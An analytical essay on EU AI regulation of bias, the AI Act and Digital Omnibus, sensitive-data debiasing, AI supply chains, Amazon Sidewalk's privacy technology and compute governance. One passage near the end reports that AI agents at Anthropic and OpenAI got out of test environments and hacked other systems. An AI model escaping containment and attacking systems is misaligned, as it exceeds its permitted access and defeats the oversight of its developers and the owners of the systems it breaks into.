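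In November 2021 EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement on the Act. They asked for wider prohibitions, duties for deployers, redress for affected people and environmental protections. All of these demands overlap with the six recommendations, but this is weak evidence of influence, because organisations that had worked on these issues for years could have made them without the recommendations.

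Similar conclusions in later research do not by themselves establish Balayn and Gürses's influence either. A Council of Europe report on algorithmic discrimination, based partly on interviews from late 2024 and early 2025, warns that algorithmic bias can worsen existing inequalities as well as reflect them. In a thesis on the AI Act, Deman (2026) argues that the Act treats bias as a technical matter of product safety and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act treats "emergent" bias, which appears once a system is in use. Balayn and Gürses had made much the same complaint about one-time checks in 2021, but so had other critics of debiasing.

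### How the Act compares

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq reported that, during the negotiations, Parliament and the Council both wanted these rules to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. It is therefore too early to know how the rules on bias will work in practice.

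Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs can become new inputs. Predictive policing is the usual example, because police record more crime where they patrol and the program then sends them back there.

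The Act did little to reduce the discretion of providers, which was Balayn and Gürses's central complaint. It does not prescribe a fairness measure, so the bank in the example could still choose its own. Most providers of high-risk systems outside biometrics also assess their own compliance, whereas Balayn and Gürses wanted independent auditors.

EU data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. Balayn and Gürses objected that the Commission had not considered the risks to the people it meant to protect. The 2024 Act kept the permission but added detailed conditions. For example, providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

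The Omnibus then widened the permission. Before adoption, its text extended the permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Mondaq reported that the EU's data protection authorities had raised concerns about this extension and insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights.

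The final version, a new Article 4a, keeps some of the strict limits. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that organisations may use sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary". DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The law now has more safeguards than the 2021 proposal that Balayn and Gürses criticised, but it lets more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias.

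Balayn and Gürses wanted checks in every setting where an organisation uses a system. The 2024 AI Act partly meets this demand. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and deployers must monitor how the system works. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. But the Act does not set standards for the working conditions of people who label data, or give deployers the rights of redress against providers that the sixth recommendation calls for.

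The AI Act's prohibitions are the closest match to the paper's demands. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race or sexual orientation, and systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. These bans were not in the 2021 proposal. They cover much of the pseudoscience that Balayn and Gürses wanted to outlaw, though many other groups were asking for similar bans. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament also approved a ban in June 2026 on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. *Beyond Debiasing* contains no demand for a ban on these apps.

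**Redress.** The 2021 proposal gave affected people no right to complain. Under the 2024 Act, anyone who believes someone has broken its rules can complain to the supervising authority. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents and, if these are not enough, request a test of the system. The Act does not let individuals trigger an audit, which the fourth recommendation had proposed.

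### Can anyone find discrimination without sensitive data?

The most serious objection to hard limits on sensitive data is that they may hide the discrimination they are meant to prevent. If the bank in the example did not know who belonged to which group, it would see 94 approvals and a 77% repayment rate, and neither figure would look wrong.

In *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that an employer who does not know applicants' ethnicity cannot easily tell whether its software rejects people of one ethnicity more often. They conclude that EU data protection law prevents such checks in many cases. They also give the arguments against an exception to that law: storing sensitive data is itself an intrusion, and someone may steal the data or use it for another purpose.

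Balayn and Gürses offer one way around the problem. For some measures of individual fairness, a tester can invent applicants who differ only in ethnicity and check whether the decision changes. This works only if the model uses ethnicity directly. A model that relies on postcodes will pass the test but may still reject most applicants from a minority neighbourhood.

Balayn and Gürses also recognise that minorities disagree about collecting data on ethnicity. Some anti-racist campaigners want police forces to keep ethnic statistics so that they can prove discrimination, but a study for the Commission found that many established anti-racist organisations and Jewish and Roma communities opposed collecting such data. Balayn and Gürses distinguish measuring discrimination from building an administrative system that sorts people by race. They accept that independent auditors may sometimes need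 sensitive data, under oversight.

This seems the right distinction, although they never specify where the hard limits should lie. It also changes the question from whether anyone should hold the data to who should hold it. An auditor could keep the ethnicity data and receive only the decisions from the bank. The Act instead gives permission to the organisations that build and use the system. In the 2024 version, one safeguard barred providers from passing the data to other parties. That protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's check.

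### What would a regulator measure?

A regulator might also object that the broader demands are impossible to enforce. An inspector can calculate approval rates, but there is no agreed way to determine whether a task is desirable or whether a hospital depends too much on its software supplier. Balayn and Gürses criticised EU policymakers for writing requirements that nobody could verify, but several of their own recommendations have the same problem.

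The objection does not apply to all of Balayn and Gürses's programme. An inspector can check whether a company sells software that it claims can infer sexual orientation from a photograph, or whether an auditor had access to the data. The first screening for bias also produces numbers. The difficulty is with the broader review that follows, for which they provide no threshold and mostly call for more research.

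A regulator who knows that the bank approved 56 people in one group and 38 in the other must still decide whether the difference is acceptable. EU discrimination law sets no general numerical limit for such differences. When a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, a court asks whether the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Deman concludes that discrimination law still governs this assessment and that the AI Act plays only a supporting role.

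## Should regulators target the infrastructure that produces AI?

Gürses's group at TU Delft argues that regulators should pay less attention to individual AI models and more to the chain of companies that supply them. A regulator who doubts a bank's credit model can question the bank if the bank built it, but many organisations rent AI from a company that rents parts of it from other companies.

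TU Delft's *Programmable Infrastructures Project* studies computational infrastructure, meaning the clouds, mobile devices and sensor networks on which companies build and run digital services. It uses the term "programmable infrastructures" for the political, economic and technical vision of placing computational infrastructure onto common infrastructures such as health care or transport. For example, a hospital that moves its appointments to a rented cloud service still owns its wards, but an outside company can now reprogram part of how the hospital works.

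### A chatbot for missing parcels

In *Misguided*, an opinion piece in *Internet Policy Review*, Balayn and Gürses (2024) argue that regulators should target this infrastructure, and they use the example of a customer looking for a missing parcel. Postal services used to answer such questions at a counter. Over two decades they moved much of this work to websites, first using software they bought or built and later using software they rented. Elderly people and people with disabilities found the websites harder to use, and anyone with an unusual problem got stuck. Policymakers mostly ignored these changes and their effects until AI chatbots arrived.

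Balayn and Gürses argue that the chatbot and the website come from the same production process. In their example, the postal service is the deployer and rents its chatbot from Salesforce. Salesforce has adapted a language model it rents from OpenAI, which relies on Microsoft's cloud, Nvidia's chips and workers who label data through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

After the agile turn, any of these companies can change its service at any time. If OpenAI updates its model and Salesforce misses the update, the chatbot may start giving nonsensical answers about parcels or stop answering some groups of customers. Even if someone debiased the earlier version, that work doesn't guarantee that the updated one is unbiased. The postal service may not know which supplier caused the problem, and even if it does, it is too small a customer to make OpenAI reverse a business decision.

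A lasting fix would therefore need coordination along the whole chain. Balayn and Gürses think Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are best placed to provide it, because they run the main clouds and make the operating systems of most phones and computers. A law that requires trustworthy AI could then make these companies more powerful. Balayn and Gürses conclude that regulators should target the production environment, meaning the infrastructure and working methods companies use to make software.

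The description of the chain is convincing, and Kostova and colleagues had already shown how a supplier's change can undo a privacy protection. But the essay gives no evidence of how often updates undo fixes. Deployers also have some defences. AI companies often sell dated versions of a model that stay the same until they are retired, and a contract can require notice of changes. These measures give the postal service time to test a new version, though it must still switch when the old one is retired.

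The larger gap is in the conclusion, because Balayn and Gürses do not say what a rule for production environments would require, or who would have to follow it. Lawmakers could address much of their example within a law about AI, by requiring chatbots to be retested after every major update.

### How privacy technology can strengthen Amazon

Balayn and Gürses expect demands for trustworthy AI to benefit the largest companies because they think demands for privacy already have. The best evidence that privacy demands had this effect is *The PET Paradox* (Van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026), a study of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques that limit by design what others can learn from or do with personal data. The study examined Amazon Sidewalk, a wireless network that runs on equipment in people's homes.

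A tracker on a lost bag can use Sidewalk to send a short encrypted message to the nearest Echo speaker or Ring camera, which may belong to a stranger. That device passes the message over its owner's internet connection to Amazon's cloud, where the tracker's manufacturer receives it.

In June 2021, Amazon used a remote software update to turn Echo and Ring devices in the United States into gateways. Owners had to opt out if they did not want this. Echo owners received an email a month before the change, and both Echo and Ring owners got a notice in their app a week before. Amazon limits the data a customer's gateways can use to 500 MB a month. In 2024, an Amazon executive said the network covered 95% of the US population.

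Van Gend and colleagues compared Amazon's technical documents and marketing with press coverage and interviews. They found 16 manufacturers that had adopted Sidewalk and interviewed a senior manager or engineer at eight of them between November 2023 and January 2024. They also interviewed an executive at a company that had not adopted it. They contacted 13 Amazon employees, but none replied.

The first part of their paradox concerns what the PETs leave unprotected. Sidewalk's encryption hides the content of messages from Amazon, and gateway owners cannot tell whose devices they are connecting. But Amazon can still see who made each device, where it is and how often it sends messages. Amazon announced Sidewalk in 2019 and first mentioned privacy in connection with it in 2020, after critics had attacked the announcement. Van Gend and colleagues infer that Amazon used a narrow promise of confidentiality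 to calm the critics while it turned people's speakers into a network for other businesses. Fifteen of the 16 manufacturers make Sidewalk devices for companies or public bodies.

The second part concerns Amazon's control over manufacturers. To put encryption keys into its devices, a manufacturer has to buy a security module, send it to Amazon for programming and connect it to a computer on the factory line. The manufacturer must also choose from five approved development kits and send all Sidewalk traffic through Amazon's cloud. Amazon can change the rules later, as it did in early 2024 when it introduced a daily limit on messages, and it can revoke the keys of a company that breaks the rules. Several interviewees, especially at smaller companies, said the work made it hard to keep up with competing networks.

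Some of this control doesn't depend on PETs, since Amazon could route every message through its cloud without encrypting anything. The PETs give Amazon the system of keys and a respectable reason for inspecting other companies' factories. Van Gend and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's requirements raise security standards in an industry with a poor record.

The interviews are mixed too. Five manufacturers were not worried that Amazon would use what it learned to compete with them, and one said that moving data to Microsoft's cloud was easy. Almost all the interviewees had chosen Sidewalk, so the sample probably over-represents satisfied customers. The comparison with other networks is stronger evidence. Thread, an open standard for home devices, gives manufacturers a wider choice of chips and leaves the choice of cloud largely to them, so a company can build a secure network without as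 much control as Amazon has.

Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic is an earlier case. Researchers and companies designed DP3T, a protocol that let phones record nearby phones without sending everyone's contacts to a central database. An app using it had to run constantly in the background, which Apple's and Google's operating systems did not allow. The two companies then built a similar protocol into those systems and let health authorities' apps connect to it. This protected privacy on a huge number of phones, but it also let Apple and Google decide how to balance privacy against usefulness to epidemiologists. Health authorities that wanted a different balance had little choice, because the two systems ran on about 99% of phones in their regions.

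### Who uses these ideas?

Research on supply chains makes the most substantial use of Gürses's work. In their FAccT paper *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) rely on Gürses and van Hoboken for their account of how software production changed. They argue that most accountability research still examines one organisation at a time, which makes less sense after the agile turn. In one of their examples, a vendor sells universities exam-monitoring software that contains Amazon's face recognition. If the face recognition works badly for some students, the exam software will too, and the university may struggle to find out why.

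Cobbe and colleagues add the idea of an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. They also cite Kostova and colleagues on the difficulty of evaluating a system whose parts come from different makers. Balayn and Gürses in turn cite Cobbe and colleagues, and thank Veale for comments on *Misguided*.

Later research addresses the same problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Cobbe and colleagues and notes that there is still relatively little documentation of which organisations depend on which. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under such a rule, OpenAI and the postal service would share responsibility if an OpenAI update broke the postal chatbot. If Gürses influenced this later work, it was probably through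 Cobbe and colleagues.

Gürses also promotes these ideas to audiences outside universities. With Miriyam Aouragh, Femke Snelting and Helen Pritchard, she runs the Institute for Technology in the Public Interest (TITiPI), which is associated with groups such as Friends of the Earth Europe. TITiPI's *Infrastructural Interactions* argues that rented software narrows the work of public institutions to logistics and optimization. Because this is Gürses's own work, it does not show that others have independently taken up her ideas.

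*Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the measurements that *Misguided* lacks. It studied more than 600 universities, drawn from seven countries and a world ranking, using records from the domain name system, which directs internet traffic to the right server. If the record for a university's email points to Google, for example, Google receives its mail. The data covered January 2015 to October 2022 and showed whether a university used a cloud service, but not how heavily.

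Universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands often outsourced core services, while those in Germany, France, Austria and Switzerland outsourced much less. The pandemic had no clear effect on the move to the large clouds, except for video calls. Fiebig and colleagues regard this dependence as a threat to academic freedom as well as privacy. In 2020, Zoom stopped staff and students at New York University from using its service for an event about censorship by Zoom and other technology companies. The differences between countries suggest that universities can still function without handing most of their IT to the large clouds.

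*The quest for data autonomy*, a University of Groningen paper by Gstrein, uses the study's finding that the shift was well under way before the pandemic. Delta, TU Delft's news site, cited the study in an article on a two-year trial of Nextcloud, an open-source alternative to services such as Teams and Google Docs. Seventy researchers at five Dutch universities were to use it until February 2027. The trial is weak evidence of the study's influence, because the researchers belong to a programme in which Gürses represents TU Delft. Erik Scherff, the university's IT director, supported offering Nextcloud but did not want to force it on staff. He also said TU Delft kept most of its data in two data centres on campus.

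The work on PETs has entered a debate about "privacy washing", the use of privacy technology to make a harmful system look acceptable. *PETs and AI*, by De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, reports on a March 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One working group concluded that nobody can evaluate a PET separately from the infrastructure it runs on. This is close to Gürses's position, but Gürses was in the group and had given a talk on the Sidewalk study, so the conclusion is not independent support for that position.

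Murphy and Shrishak (2026) are somewhat more independent of Gürses, although Shrishak shared a panel with her in 2024. Their report from Maynooth University and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, cites *The PET Paradox* for the claim that a few companies control the infrastructure that modern PETs require. It also cites a 2010 paper by Gürses and Bettina Berendt to support its main argument, that PETs reduce privacy to confidentiality.

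Their two cases limit the claim about power, because control of the infrastructure let Apple and Google propose new systems but did not guarantee that they could keep them. Apple dropped a plan to scan photos on people's phones for child abuse material after experts objected. Google retired much of Privacy Sandbox, its replacement for advertising cookies, after regulatory scrutiny and poor adoption.

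### Is little of this specific to AI?

Balayn and Gürses ask what is specific to AI in their account of production and answer, "Not a lot!" They mean that companies make and deliver AI services in much the same way as other online services. They still accept that AI models cause harms of their own, such as invented answers, leaks of private data and copyright infringement.

But they also describe recent AI techniques as incremental progress that companies present as breakthroughs, a description that has held up poorly since September 2024. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based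 tasks. It was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Agents that can complete more than a day's programming can also cause kinds of damage that are beyond a postal chatbot.

Some of these risks come with the model wherever it runs. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Better terms for deployers would not have prevented this, because the agents were still in testing. A company that publishes a model for download cannot change anyone's copy remotely, which would suit the postal service. But a model that is good at breaking into computers will be good at it on any server, and rules for the large clouds will not apply to someone who runs it elsewhere.

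More capable AI could increase or reduce deployers' dependence on the companies that produce it. Most deployers still rent the strongest models, which the provider can alter or withdraw. A postal service that has replaced its staff with an agent has more to lose from a bad update than one that uses a chatbot for simple questions. However, Balayn and Gürses attribute the move to rented software partly to the cost and frequent failure of in-house projects, and capable programming agents could make those projects cheaper. The postal service would then own its software, but it would probably have to rent the agent that maintains it.

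Regulators have reasons to examine both AI models and the infrastructure that produces them, because testing what a model can do does not show whether a hospital can leave its supplier, and a dangerous model remains dangerous even if the hospital has the right to leave.

### Two other views of infrastructure

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also thinks "AI" is the wrong target. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) describes AI as part of a global system of devices, networks, data and software. In *It's just distributed computing*, he adds that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns then.

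Mueller starts from a similar point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Balayn and Gürses want regulators to govern the wider system, while Mueller warns in a 2025 conference abstract that attempts to govern AI often end up trying to control that whole system. Mueller considers such proposals either unworkable or extraordinarily centralising. The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, prefers rules for particular applications, such as flight control. It also argues that regulators can rarely foresee the effects of a new technology more than three or four years ahead.

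Mueller's warning is about AI regulation in general, but it also applies to *Misguided*. Nearly every company that makes online software uses agile methods, so a law on agile production could cover most of the industry. Rules for applications can also solve part of the supply-chain problem. An aviation authority can forbid unapproved software updates in aircraft, whichever supplier they come from. This works less well for a postal service's chatbot, because no specialised authority is likely to check it before each update.

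Researchers in compute governance, which uses access to computing power to oversee AI, see an advantage in the concentration that worries Gürses. A government can supervise a few large cloud companies more easily than thousands of AI developers. Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies could keep records of large AI projects, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

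The Sidewalk study suggests a risk in regulating AI through cloud companies. Amazon already inspects manufacturers and can cut them off, and a legal duty to police customers would give cloud companies another reason to treat AI developers the same way. It would also give governments a reason to keep the market concentrated. Breaking up the cloud companies, though, could make a dangerous training project harder to notice. Publicly supervised checks with a right of appeal might limit the companies' power over developers, but regulators would still face a tradeoff between reducing concentration and detecting dangerous projects.

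### What the EU regulates

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, mostly take the approach that Balayn and Gürses criticise. Providers must document these models, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold uses a measure taken from compute governance, but the Act does not require cloud companies to monitor their customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026).

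Other parts of the Act require providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, and suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access those systems need. Balayn and Gürses call the division of duties along the supply chain "promising" but say that the Act does not account for continuous updates or concentrated infrastructure. Their own example, a postal chatbot, would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties on suppliers to high-risk systems would not apply.

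EU rules on cloud services come closer to what they want. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers switch to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on very powerful platforms. Van Gend and colleagues described the investigation as still under way in 2026.

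By contrast, the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would exclude some data from the definition of personal data when a company has replaced the identifying details with codes. The exclusion would apply to organisations that cannot identify the people concerned. Murphy and Shrishak warn that this would reward technical disguises and favour large platforms.

The right to switch clouds also doesn't remove much of the dependence that *The PET Paradox* describes. Amazon planned to bring Sidewalk to the EU later in 2026. A European manufacturer that joined could use the Data Act to move its stored data to another cloud, but its devices would still contain Sidewalk keys, and their Sidewalk messages would still have to pass through Amazon's cloud.
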